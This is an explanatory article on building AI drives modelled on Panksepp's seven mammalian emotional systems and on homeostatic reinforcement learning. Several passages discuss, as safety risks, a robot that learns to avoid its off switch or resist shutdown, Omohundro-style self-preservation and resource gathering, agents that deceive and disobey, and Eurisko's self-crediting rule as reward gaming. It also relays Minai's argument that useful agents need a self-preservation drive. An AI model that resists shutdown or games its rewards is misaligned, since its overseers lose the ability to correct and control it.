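# Motivational systems for AI modelled on animal drives

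## Drives, reward functions and the seven emotional systems of mammals

A motivational system determines what an animal or machine pursues, what it avoids and how much effort it spends on either. In most work on artificial intelligence, designers define a single measure of success, then build or train a system to score well on it. Animals, by contrast, are motivated by hunger, fear, curiosity, attachment to their young and other drives that come and go. A smaller group of researchers proposes giving artificial agents several built-in drives of this kind. Many of them take their list from affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotional feelings, and above all from Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017), who described seven emotional systems common to all mammals.

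Two imaginary household robots show the difference between a reward function and a set of drives. The first robot has a single score, which rises for every clean dish and every square metre of vacuumed floor and falls for breakages. It chooses the actions it expects to earn the most points. If a toddler starts to cry in the next room, it goes on vacuuming, because crying doesn't affect its score. The second robot has a pressure to recharge that grows as the battery drains, a pressure to inspect unfamiliar things, a caution that rises near stairs and moving people, and a pressure to attend to anyone in distress. On a quiet morning, the pressure to inspect is strongest, so the robot explores a rearranged cupboard. When the toddler cries, the pressure to attend becomes stronger, and the robot goes to fetch a parent. An hour later, its battery is low and it returns to its dock. A designer could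 add crying to the first robot's score, but the two designs would still differ, because only the second robot's priorities shift with its own condition.

### Rewards, utilities and drives

Both robots are agents, meaning systems that repeatedly take in information about their surroundings and act on them. Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, training usually aims at the highest expected value of

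$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a clean plate ten steps away is worth about a third of a clean plate now.

A utility function gives a number to every outcome, and an observer can describe the agent as choosing the action with the highest expected number. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility function gives 10 to a clean kitchen, 0 to an untouched kitchen, and −20 to a clean kitchen with a broken vase. If the robot works fast, it always finishes but breaks the vase one time in ten, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If it works slowly, it breaks nothing but finishes only six times in ten, so its expected utility is 6, and the robot therefore works fast.

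The reward function, which is part of the training set-up, is easy to confuse with the utility function, which describes the finished agent's choices. A robot trained with rewards in a house where dirty dishes were always in the sink may end up choosing as if its goal were an empty sink. The utility function that fits those choices would then differ from the reward function used in training.

A drive is an internal process that pushes an agent toward or away from a kind of situation, with a strength that varies over time. The second robot's pressure to recharge is a drive, which is negligible at 90 per cent charge and stronger than almost everything else at 5 per cent. A designer can combine drives with rewards by computing the reward from the drives, for instance by rewarding the robot whenever a need shrinks. An instinct is an unlearned tendency to respond to a kind of situation in a characteristic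 way, as when a young mammal cries on losing its mother. Designers sometimes loosely call an artificial version a pseudo-instinct. The second robot would have a pseudo-instinct if it turned toward the sound of crying before any training.

### The seven systems

Panksepp began as a clinical psychology student in a mental hospital and moved into brain research because he thought better treatment required understanding emotion. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, trace how his list of emotional systems grew. In 1982 it had four entries, which he then called Expectancy, Rage, Fear and Panic. By the time of his 1998 book *Affective Neuroscience*, it had seven. He left out hunger because he put bodily needs in a separate category, and social dominance because he thought animals learn it.

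*Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, Panksepp's 2007 reply to a critic, explains why the names are in capitals. FEAR, for example, refers to a specific brain system that may be necessary for fearful behaviour and feeling but is far from sufficient for everything people mean by the word "fear".

*Affective neuroscience of the emotional BrainMind* (Panksepp, 2010) and *The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains* (Panksepp, 2011) briefly describe each system. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* (Leconstant and Spitz, 2022) compiles the brain regions and typical behaviours. One region, the periaqueductal gray (PAG) deep in the midbrain, is part of all seven systems.

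| System | Typical trigger | What the animal does | Apparent feeling | Main brain regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Unmet needs, novelty, cues that predict food or other resources | Sniffs, explores, approaches, stalks prey | Eager anticipation, interest | Ventral tegmental area, medial forebrain bundle, nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Restraint, irritation, frustration | Attacks, bites | Anger | Medial amygdala, hypothalamus, dorsal PAG |
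| FEAR | Pain, danger, sudden sounds | Freezes or flees | Anxiety, dread | Amygdala, medial hypothalamus, PAG |
| LUST | Sex hormones from puberty on, potential mates | Courts, mates | Sexual desire | Amygdala, preoptic and ventromedial hypothalamus, PAG |
| CARE | Hormonal changes late in pregnancy, cries of the young | Feeds, warms, holds, grooms | Tenderness | Anterior cingulate, preoptic area, ventral tegmental area, ventral PAG |
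| PANIC/GRIEF | Separation from a caregiver | Gives distress calls, searches for company | Loneliness, sadness | Anterior cingulate, dorsomedial thalamus, dorsal PAG |
| PLAY | A playmate, especially after a spell without play | Chases, pounces, wrestles | Social joy | Parafascicular thalamus, dorsomedial diencephalon, PAG |

SEEKING differs somewhat from the other six systems. Panksepp described it as a general urge to explore that has no particular object at first, but attaches to food, water, mates or company as the animal learns what predicts them. It also contributes to every other system, so an animal uses it when looking for a mate or for its lost mother. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, a recent restatement of the framework, no mammal would leave the nest without SEEKING. RAGE partly depends on it too, since being blocked from something the animal is after can provoke anger.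 A designer who built the seven systems as independent drives would lose these connections.

Solms, a neuroscientist and psychoanalyst who worked with Panksepp, calls the systems drives, though the choice of term is partly a matter of taste. *The Emergence of Psychoanalytic Metaneuropsychology* describes this usage and distinguishes these relational drives from the bodily drives for food, sleep and warmth. Both kinds count as drives in an artificial agent. The second robot has a bodily drive tied to its battery and a relational drive tied to its response to crying.

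### What makes a system primary

Panksepp set six conditions for a basic emotional system:

1. It produces a characteristic pattern of instinctive action.
2. At first, only a few unlearned stimuli set it off.
3. The arousal lasts longer than the event that caused it.
4. The arousal regulates which sensory inputs get through.
5. It controls learning and helps to shape higher mental functions.
6. As the animal matures, higher brain regions come to regulate it.

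A robot's ordinary low-battery routine meets the first two conditions on the list because it has a fixed trigger and a fixed response. It fails others because it stops as soon as the charge recovers, it doesn't change how the robot processes camera images, and the robot doesn't learn from it which rooms have sockets. FEAR in a rat does involve learning, since the animal freezes again when an experimenter returns it to a place where it was once hurt.

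The third condition, persistence of arousal, has the weakest support. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, admitted that researchers had not studied it well, and that in people the feelings evoked by an electric current in the midbrain fade quickly once the current stops. His explanation was that no train of thought keeps them going.

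Panksepp also divided emotional life into three levels. The primary level is innate and consists of the seven emotional systems, bodily feelings such as thirst, and sensory feelings such as the pleasure of a taste. The secondary level is simple learning, which includes classical conditioning (learning that one event predicts another), instrumental conditioning (learning that an action predicts a result) and emotional habits. The tertiary level is reflection, meaning thought, planning, rumination and deliberate intention. It depends on the neocortex, the large outer layer of the mammalian brain.

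Rats' fear of cats shows how the secondary level builds on the primary. At first, a young rat's FEAR system responds to little besides pain, sudden noises and the smell of a cat. Panksepp wrote that the rat comes to fear the sight of a cat only after a threatening encounter. Innate responses like these are simple to specify, because evolution had to encode only a few triggers and could leave the rest to experience. That simplicity is much of the attraction for engineers. A designer would build the primary level by hand, use reinforcement learning for the secondary level, and leave reflection to whatever planning ability the machine has. Panksepp's evidence covers only part of this scheme, since he held that animal experiments tell us a lot about innate responses and conditioning but hardly anything about reflection.

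The levels also clear up a confusion about dopamine, the brain chemical most closely tied to SEEKING. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz made this quantity famous in brain research. A diagram in Emotion Researcher's *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications* places SEEKING at the primary level, the learned "wanting" studied by Kent Berridge at the secondary, and Schultz's prediction error only at the tertiary. Panksepp argued that equating SEEKING with prediction errors mixes up levels of analysis. If he was right, a standard learning algorithm captures something that SEEKING makes possible but lacks the restless urge underneath it, unless a designer adds one.

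### The evidence from animals

The oldest evidence comes from electrical stimulation. In the 1930s the physiologist Walter Hess made friendly cats furious by passing current into the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. He published the result as "sham rage" because he feared behaviourist colleagues would otherwise ignore the work, but he regretted the phrase late in life. A crude current can't specify the movements of an attack, so if it produces a well-organized one, the organization must already be in the circuit.

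An animal's behaviour alone does not show whether the animal finds the underlying state pleasant or unpleasant. In his dissertation work on rats, Panksepp electrically stimulated different brain sites to evoke two kinds of attack: an angry assault on another rat and a quiet, predatory bite directed at a mouse. Davis and Montag recount that when the rats could control the current, they worked to switch off the angry attack and to get more of the predatory one. An observer might call both behaviours "aggression", but Panksepp assigned the first to the RAGE system and the second to SEEKING. Anyone who designs an artificial drive by copying outward behaviour could likewise mistake two different drives for one.

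Combining stimulation with surgery shows how the parts of one system depend on each other. Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger evoked rage in cats from three sites, which were, from highest to lowest, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the PAG. Damage to either the hypothalamus or the PAG abolished rage evoked from the amygdala, but rage evoked from the PAG survived damage to both higher sites. The core of the rage response is therefore low in the brain, and the higher sites act through it.

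The systems also respond differently to drugs. Benzodiazepines, the standard anti-anxiety medicines, reduce fear but do little for the distress of a young animal separated from its mother. Very low doses of opioids do roughly the reverse, and morphine at such doses quietened the cries of isolated puppies. Panksepp took this as a sign that FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF are distinct systems, even though both are unpleasant. Researchers still dispute how distinct all seven systems are from one another.

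In a second line of research, Panksepp's group removed the neocortex from newborn rats in 1994 and watched them play as juveniles. The rats invited play and joined in about as vigorously as intact ones. They pinned their partners less often and for shorter periods, which the group attributed to clumsier movement and duller touch. In a separate demonstration, sixteen graduate students watched two young rats, one with its cortex and one without, for half an hour and tried to tell which was which. Most chose wrongly, according to Davis and Montag. This small demonstration proves little on its own, but a lesion study also suggests that play depends on regions below the cortex. Damage to the parafascicular region of the thalamus, though much less extensive than removing the neocortex, cut pinning by 73 per cent and reduced invitations to play.

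The cortex still matters for playing well. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that rats need it, particularly the prefrontal part, to adjust their play to what a partner does and who the partner is. The cortex also seems to restrain play. Rats with early damage to the right frontal lobe played more than normal and were more active. An extra hour of play a day for a week reduced both, and it also calmed rats without the damage. Panksepp's group suggested that play helps the frontal cortex mature, which would make PLAY a drive that trains its own regulator. The proposal fits his fifth and sixth conditions well, but a drop in activity after a week of extra play is not enough to demonstrate it.

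The third kind of evidence is the sounds animals make, such as the calls of rats, which are too high for humans to hear. Rats make long calls at around 22 kilohertz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at around 50 kilohertz during play. They chirp most intensely when a person tickles them, and they stop as soon as anything unpleasant happens. Panksepp reported that rats would also press to stimulate themselves at every brain site where a current produced chirps. He concluded that the calls directly indicate how the animal feels, and compared the chirps to children's laughter.

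The self-stimulation results directly support the claim that the chirps accompany states the rat will work to obtain. Whether the rat feels joy is a separate question. Panksepp argued that it does, because rewards and punishments are ordinarily conscious in people, the circuits are much the same across mammals, and human patients report matching emotions when surgeons stimulate the corresponding sites. One such patient described being "scared to death" with nothing frightening in the room. A sceptic can answer that working for a reward doesn't prove feeling, since the first household robot also works for reward. The shared anatomy partly answers this objection for rats, but the argument doesn't extend to robots. Designers can leave the question open, because a drive can steer behaviour and learning whether or not anyone feels it.

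### Which drives, how strong, and how they interact

Anyone who wants to copy this arrangement in a machine first has to decide which drives to include. The seven systems serve the needs of mammals, which must find food, escape predators, mate and raise helpless young. A household robot could clearly use something like SEEKING and CARE, but it has no use for LUST. RAGE is harder to judge. It helps an animal overcome restraint, but a robot that resists restraint is a hazard. Panksepp also left the list open, writing of "at least" seven systems.

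The designer must also decide how strong each drive should be, which in animals varies. Hormones strengthen the CARE system a few days before birth. Rats deprived of play pounce on each other when they meet, and adults play less than juveniles. A drive that is too strong or too weak does harm. Panksepp linked an overactive SEEKING system to impulsive behaviour and mania, and an underactive one to depression. For the robot, the designer must choose how loud a cry has to be before it interrupts the vacuuming, and how quickly the drive to respond weakens once a parent has arrived.

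The interactions between the systems are the least understood part, though some are well described. An infant's crying arouses the parent's own PANIC/GRIEF system, which then arouses CARE. Play uses moves from fighting and fleeing without the intent to harm, and Leconstant and Spitz warn that it can turn into real fighting or fleeing. Accounts of other links differ. Leconstant and Spitz hold that RAGE, FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF inhibit SEEKING when they are active. Panksepp proposed that RAGE and FEAR can also facilitate it, which would explain why an animal searches hard for a way out. Both could be true at different intensities or moments, but a programmer must give each connection a definite sign and size, and Panksepp wrote in 2011 that no one had yet mapped these relationships empirically.

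## Which mammalian drives to copy into a machine

A designer can copy all seven of Panksepp's systems or only some of them. Sarma and Hay (2016) took all seven in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They wanted future AI systems to have goals compatible with human values, and argued that the emotional systems people share with other mammals are a good place to start.

### Mammalian values as a starting assumption

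Sarma and Hay start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable machine therefore won't acquire human values just by being capable. As an example, they imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family cat is nutritious but doesn't understand what the cat means to the family, and so serves it for dinner.

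Nobody knows how to write human values down in full, because they are complicated and often contradict one another. Sarma and Hay therefore favour machines that infer values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The algorithm has to start with some assumption about what people might want, and a more accurate one lets it learn from fewer examples. That matters if the machine is already acting in the world and can do damage while it learns.

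Sarma and Hay give no numbers, but a small example shows the effect. A robot watches a parent with a crying baby and wants to know whether the parent cares about the baby or only wants quiet. Suppose that picking up the baby, as opposed to shutting the door, is three times as likely if the parent cares. Each time the robot sees it happen, the odds in favour of caring triple:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ observations} = \text{starting odds} \times 3^n$$

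A robot that starts with even odds needs three observations to be at least 95 per cent sure that the parent cares. If it assumes that parents have a CARE system and starts at 4 to 1 in favour, it needs two. If it starts at 9 to 1 against, it needs five.

Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. From this division they assume that only the mammalian values go into the machine at the outset. The machine's intelligence replaces human cognition, and the machine may learn the cultural part from what people do and write. In a thought experiment, a machine with a mammalian core studies the world's digitised literature, films and online news, and gradually reflects the finer points of human society.

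Sarma and Hay also suggest that the core may be much simpler than human disagreements make it look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, their wishes seem to conflict, but if the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. They hope that a very intelligent machine could resolve larger conflicts in the same way, by tracing them back to values that everyone shares. This is optimistic, because shared values can also cause conflict, as when two dogs fight over a bone they both want.

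Sarma and Hay recommend anthropomorphic design, which means deliberately building a particular machine to share important features with the human mind. This differs from what they call anthropomorphic bias, the naive belief that machines will turn out like people, which they see in films about robots that want to enslave humanity. Someone who rejects the bias has a reason to consider the design, because a machine won't have anything like CARE unless somebody builds it in.

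The paper sketches a research programme. It has no equations or experiments, assigns no weights to the seven systems, and gives no rule for what the machine should do when two of them conflict. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they pass over the controversies within neuroscience. As a test, they suggest using inverse reinforcement learning, once the technology allows it, to infer goals from large collections of videos of people and of other mammals, and then comparing the two sets of goals.

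It is also unclear whether the seven systems are meant to describe human values or to be the machine's own. If they are a first guess about human values, the machine needs a model of RAGE and LUST but doesn't need to have either. But Sarma and Hay also describe a machine guided by "mammalian values merged with AI cognition", which would have the drives itself. They build on three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the first of which is that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. A machine with its own FEAR system would seem to violate that principle.

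Two years later, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offered a different division. The first part is still the seven systems, perhaps with curiosity and skill acquisition added. The second is a set of reward systems with human-specific elaborations, such as family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving. The third is whatever people have produced by deliberating about their values. This version allows that people may innately find some things rewarding that other mammals don't. If so, a machine with the seven systems and high intelligence would still lack part of what motivates people.

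### Other selections

Some researchers start with a narrower set of drives. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017) considered artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) built by imitating the essential computations of the human brain. They concentrated on basic drives that promote social interaction, such as caregiving and affiliation. They thought the system might need these drives to develop its cognitive abilities at all, and that the drives could also make it friendlier to people. They also wanted rewards to shrink once the system has satisfied a need, so that it doesn't pursue any one thing without limit. Geoffrey Hinton, who proposes giving AI maternal instincts, narrows the set further, to something like CARE.

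Jilk and Seth Herd, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later drew different conclusions from it. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk proposed raising a human-like AI in a caring and supportive environment, much as parents raise a child. He accepted that nobody could know what goals it would have as an adult, and hoped they would include preserving humanity. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd still endorses much of the 2017 reasoning but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment on Jilk's essay that somebody must first understand human social instincts well enough to write them in code.

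Two papers from a 2014 symposium start from what almost any agent needs, whatever its brain is like. Morgan Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* lists five drives: self-preservation, rationality, self-improvement, resource collection and community. The list draws on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources because this helps with nearly any goal. In Waser's account, these drives influence an animal's choices through emotions. Hunger, pain and fear serve self-preservation, while love, loneliness, gratitude and trust serve community.

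Waser's list is more general than Panksepp's, since it applies even to a plant turning toward the light, but it is harder to turn into a program. Panksepp's FEAR has known triggers and responses, such as freezing at a sudden noise. Waser's "self-preservation" covers hundreds of possible triggers and responses that the designer would have to choose among.

Mark Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, is more concerned with protecting good motives from the agent's own reasoning. He expects cooperation to beat selfishness in the long run, because many diverse agents do better than one immense agent. But he concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wants an AI to have moral emotions, modelled on guilt and shame, that it cannot edit and that can overrule its calculations. Neither guilt nor shame is among the seven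 systems.

Waser's evidence that self-editing is dangerous comes from Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, which could invent new rules for its own reasoning and score their worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. They eventually protected a small part of the code from modification, and Waser proposes the same protection for emotions. He also wants an unbreakable emotional rule that no agent should want to be without equals, as a safeguard against concentrated power. Panksepp's list has no drive that would support this rule, so a designer would have to invent one.

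Minai (2025), in *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, argues that drives are unavoidable. In Minai's view, an agent working in a complicated and hazardous world has to set its own sub-goals, which requires curiosity and drives to explore, learn and preserve itself. Without these, even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need constant instruction. But drives also bring risk. Minai thinks they form a hierarchy rooted in a few primal ones, notably self-preservation, which gives rise to risk avoidance and dominance-seeking. An agent autonomous and creative enough to be useful can also deceive and disobey.

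Minai concludes that the best achievable outcome is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect about the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals. To achieve this, Minai recommends building agents with drives and mental processes more like those of animals, so that people and machines can understand each other. Minai also recommends teaching the agents values in stages from the start.

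The argument that useful agents need self-preservation rests mostly on the example of animals, which evolved where those without it died. A delivery robot can avoid traffic because its reward function penalises damage, without any general urge to survive. Agents built on language models also do useful work, although nobody designed them to feel hunger or fear. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a critic of Omohundro who took the opposite view to Minai. The critic thought the simplest solution was to avoid autonomy and animal-like goals. A designer who agrees won't need a list of drives, but will have to give up machines that act for long without supervision.

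### Leaving out LUST, RAGE or FEAR

Suppose the designer of the second household robot, the one with drives, begins with all seven systems and considers which to remove.

LUST is the easiest drive to leave out, because robots are made in factories and don't need to reproduce. Without it, the robot also has no drive to court its owners. But if the robot learns what people want by watching them, its starting assumptions about people should still include LUST, or it will have trouble understanding behaviour such as dating.

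RAGE, which Davis and Montag describe as a system for competing for and defending resources, is a harder case. A robot that resists restraint is a hazard, especially when someone is trying to switch it off, but one without RAGE may give up on a stuck door too easily. The designer could restore some of that persistence by making a blocked robot search harder for another route, which is closer to SEEKING.

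Removing RAGE doesn't make the robot harmless. Panksepp attributed a rat's predatory bite to SEEKING, and by analogy a robot with a strong SEEKING drive and no RAGE might push a person aside to reach its goal. Omohundro's argument supports this, since an agent can compete for resources without anger. A designer worried about aggression therefore also has to limit SEEKING or make sure that CARE can override it.

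Both omitting FEAR and including it carry large risks. Caution near stairs, hot surfaces and moving people protects the robot and sometimes people too. The worry is that a machine that fears for its own survival will resist being switched off. One compromise is to give the robot only a few innate fear triggers, as a young rat has, and limit them to falling, collisions and overheating, excluding shutdown.

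Learning could undo this compromise even if the designer chooses the innate triggers carefully, because the robot, like a rat, would acquire new fears. If a technician's repairs set off the robot's collision sensors and the technician then always turns the robot off, it may learn to avoid the technician, and later the off switch. The designer would have to disable the damage signals during maintenance, or prevent FEAR from attaching to the people who maintain the robot.

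Removing one system can also weaken another. Panksepp wrote in 2007 that the systems have partly distinct circuits below the cortex but all overlap and interact abundantly. PANIC/GRIEF, for example, helps to arouse a parent's CARE, so a designer who removes it has to give CARE a new trigger. PANIC/GRIEF still looks like another candidate for removal, because a robot that becomes distressed when left alone would be a nuisance and might learn to stop its owners from leaving.

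### The dispute over basic emotions

Choosing among the systems one by one makes sense only if they are separate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that emotions are separate. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), she challenged the assumption that anger, fear, sadness and a few other emotions are natural kinds, meaning categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone perceives them. Members of a natural kind should either share a distinctive cluster of observable properties or have the same underlying cause.

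Anger shows the difficulty. A driver yells and shakes a fist, someone sits seething in a boardroom, and a child throws a toy. People call all three angry, but they behave differently, so if anger is a single emotion, they would have to share a mechanism in the brain. Barrett argues that the evidence doesn't support definable boundaries between emotions in the brain or the body. In her view, people group varied events under one word because of how they perceive them. She holds that the only basic feelings are positive and negative, and that people build particular emotions from these using learned concepts.

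Panksepp replied that she had relied on the wrong evidence. Her case drew mainly on brain scans and bodily measurements in people, which show what accompanies an emotion but not what causes it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common kind of scan, requires people to lie still, so they can't sob or wrestle during it. It also measures the fast activity of the cortex better than that of the slow, tightly packed circuits below it. Studies using positron-emission tomography (PET), which lets people reach a strong emotional state before the scan, had found distinct patterns for sadness, fear, anger and joy.

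His main evidence again came from electrically stimulating deep brain sites. Surgeons had brought on acute sadness, panic or mirthful laughter in human patients by stimulating different places. Drugs also separate states that a good-or-bad scale would group together. Stimulants such as amphetamine increase the eager excitement of SEEKING but sharply reduce PLAY, although both are pleasant.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the brain supplies nothing more specific than good and bad feelings. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly seven systems, since evoking an organised attack with an electric current doesn't show where one system ends and the next begins. Panksepp also accepted that most everyday emotions are complex mixtures shaped by learning, and thought his theory and Barrett's approach could coexist. By his account, Barrett left open whether animals have such systems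 for controlling behaviour, so much of the dispute is about feelings.

In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2022) makes a different objection. He accepts that mammals inherit circuits that detect threats and produce freezing, flight and a racing heart, but he calls them defensive survival circuits and denies that they produce fear. On his account, information about a threat takes two routes, one to the amygdala, which controls behaviour and bodily responses, and one to circuits in the cortex that help to assemble the conscious feeling. Threatening images shown too briefly to notice activate the amygdala and trigger bodily responses, but people report no fear. Some patients with damage to the amygdala can still have emotional experiences.

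The evidence from patients counts against the popular idea that the amygdala is the brain's fear centre. It counts less against Panksepp, who had written that the amygdala is not a prime site for producing feelings. The images are harder for him to explain, although he could answer that they arouse the system too weakly for anyone to feel it. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary sympathetic to Panksepp, objects that LeDoux's definition of emotion is too strict because it requires an abstract representation of oneself.

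*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a 2025 review, describes the debate between theories of distinct emotions and theories based on a few dimensions as ongoing. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents another alternative, Rolls's theory, which has no short list of basic emotions and instead classifies emotions by the specific reward or punishment involved, how it is delivered and what the animal can do about it. A designer who follows Rolls would start by listing everything the robot should find rewarding or punishing, and the list could have many more than seven items.

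In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron cite Barrett's criticism and propose an organised effort to check the findings on which a theory of human values would rest. They want researchers to identify "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work, and to repeat those studies first. By 2018 they had set up an online project to collect suggestions for studies to repeat. Repeating an experiment can show that its result is reliable, but Barrett and LeDoux mostly dispute what the results mean. For disputes of this kind, the proposal includes workshops and expert discussions on the controversies most worth resolving.

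### Whether an engineer needs the list to be true of brains

An engineer who only wants a robot to slow down near stairs and go to a crying child doesn't need to settle whether animal drives involve feeling. LeDoux's account suits this engineer because a programmer can write a circuit that detects danger and produces a defensive response, without making any claim about feeling. Flies have circuits for freezing, and the engineer can copy what such a circuit does without deciding whether a fly is afraid.

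Barrett's view has more practical consequences because it suggests a simpler machine, which has one signal for good and bad and learns everything else. Panksepp argued against this design without relying on brain anatomy. Hunger and thirst prompt an animal to eat and drink well before its reserves of energy and water run dangerously low. He asked how feelings could anticipate such different needs if they came only in positive and negative versions. The argument is not decisive for a machine, because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a single reward number and can still learn from its battery gauge and microphone whether to recharge or fetch a parent. Separate drives might help it learn faster or behave better before it has learned, which engineers can test by building both designs.

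Whether the list is true matters more when it serves as a starting guess about people, as in Sarma and Hay's proposal. In the example of the crying baby, a robot with a bad guess needed two more observations than a robot with no guess at all. Leaving out a human motive altogether is worse, because a robot that gives the motive zero probability will never discover it. Zero multiplied by three any number of times is still zero. Social dominance, for instance, is not among Panksepp's seven systems, so a robot that took his list as complete could watch office politics for years without considering that people want status.

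The copied drives need to match an animal's most closely when the purpose is to make machines predictable. Minai hopes that people will understand agents with familiar drives, and Jilk argues that centuries of experience with children are a better guide than none, but both arguments require the machine to closely resemble a person or animal. One commenter on Jilk's essay objected that small errors quickly make the machine less safe, and that a slightly wrong copy could resemble a seriously disturbed person who thinks millions of times faster than anyone else. The same objection applies to deliberate omissions. No one has long experience of a creature with SEEKING and CARE but no RAGE, LUST or FEAR, so each system a designer removes for safety also makes the machine harder to predict from what people know about animals.

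Sarma and colleagues propose detailed simulations of whole animals, beginning with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and going on to the fruit fly and the zebrafish. Each simulated nervous system would control a simulated body. Researchers could then give the simulated animals tests designed for AI, for instance to see how prone they are to reward hacking. Reward hacking, whose natural equivalent is addiction, means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers could also add new parts to the simulated brain and see whether they reduce the problem.

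The 2018 paper doesn't report any such test, and its authors expected the work to be very difficult. Minai wrote in 2025 that detailed simulations were becoming feasible for animals like the fruit fly but would be prohibitively difficult to scale up even to rodents. Designers could still learn something about defence and the search for food from worms and flies. These animals are a poor guide to CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY, which Davis and Montag associate with the more social life of mammals.

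## Drives as departures from a set point

After choosing a list of drives, a designer needs a formula for each one. The most fully developed formula comes from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and similar quantities within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, the value at which the need is satisfied, much as a thermostat has a target temperature. Unlike a thermostat, which has a single response to a cold room, a thirsty animal has to find water and reach it, and it mostly learns how from experience.

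In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and is rewarded for bringing its needs closer to their set points. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) developed the theory to explain animal behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) argues that it could also serve robots, because it derives rewards from the agent's own body. The designer still chooses the needs and set points, which then determine the rewards.

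### From needs to rewards

The theory describes a body as a list of numbers, one for each regulated quantity. The internal state at time $t$ is $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, and the set point is $H^* = (h_1^*, \dots, h_N^*)$. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as the distance between the two:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ set the shape of the function. If both are 2, $D$ is ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome $K_t$, such as a drink of water, moves the state from $H_t$ to $H_t + K_t$, and its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

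$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

$D$ is a single number that covers every need at once, although some designers give each need its own learner instead.

The arithmetic is easiest with $m = 1$ and $n = 2$, which makes $D$ the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose the household robot with drives has a deficit of 0.6 in battery charge and 0.2 in inspecting unfamiliar things. Its drive is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. It can now reduce either deficit by 0.2:

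- Some charging leaves deficits of 0.4 and 0.2, so the drive falls to 0.20 and the reward is 0.20.
- Some inspecting leaves deficits of 0.6 and 0, so the drive falls to 0.36 and the reward is 0.04.

Reducing the larger deficit brings five times as much reward as reducing the smaller one by the same amount, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule that puts charging first. Exploring automatically takes priority once the battery is nearly full and the robot has seen nothing new for hours.

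An animal that drinks past its set point gets less reward than one that stops there. If its only deficit is 0.2 in water, drinking 0.2 gives a reward of 0.04. If it drinks 0.4, it ends up as far above the set point as it was below, and the reward is zero. If it drinks 0.6, the reward is −0.12.

Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with $n > m > 1$, because the formula then reproduces four patterns in animal behaviour. Below the set point, larger outcomes are more rewarding, and food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Animals prefer a guaranteed payoff to a risky one with the same average. A strong need also makes relief of an unrelated need less rewarding. The sum of squares lacks this last property, since each deficit contributes to it separately. With $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, removing a deficit of 0.2 gives a reward of about 0.089 if it is the only deficit, but about 0.009 if there is also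 a deficit of 0.6 elsewhere. With these exponents, a robot would get much less reward from a new cupboard when its battery was low.

### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that, for an agent that discounts future rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. The proof is short if time moves in steps. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, and adding up the discounted rewards, gives

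$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, the drive it starts with. If $\gamma$ is below 1, it can increase the total only by making the later drives smaller.

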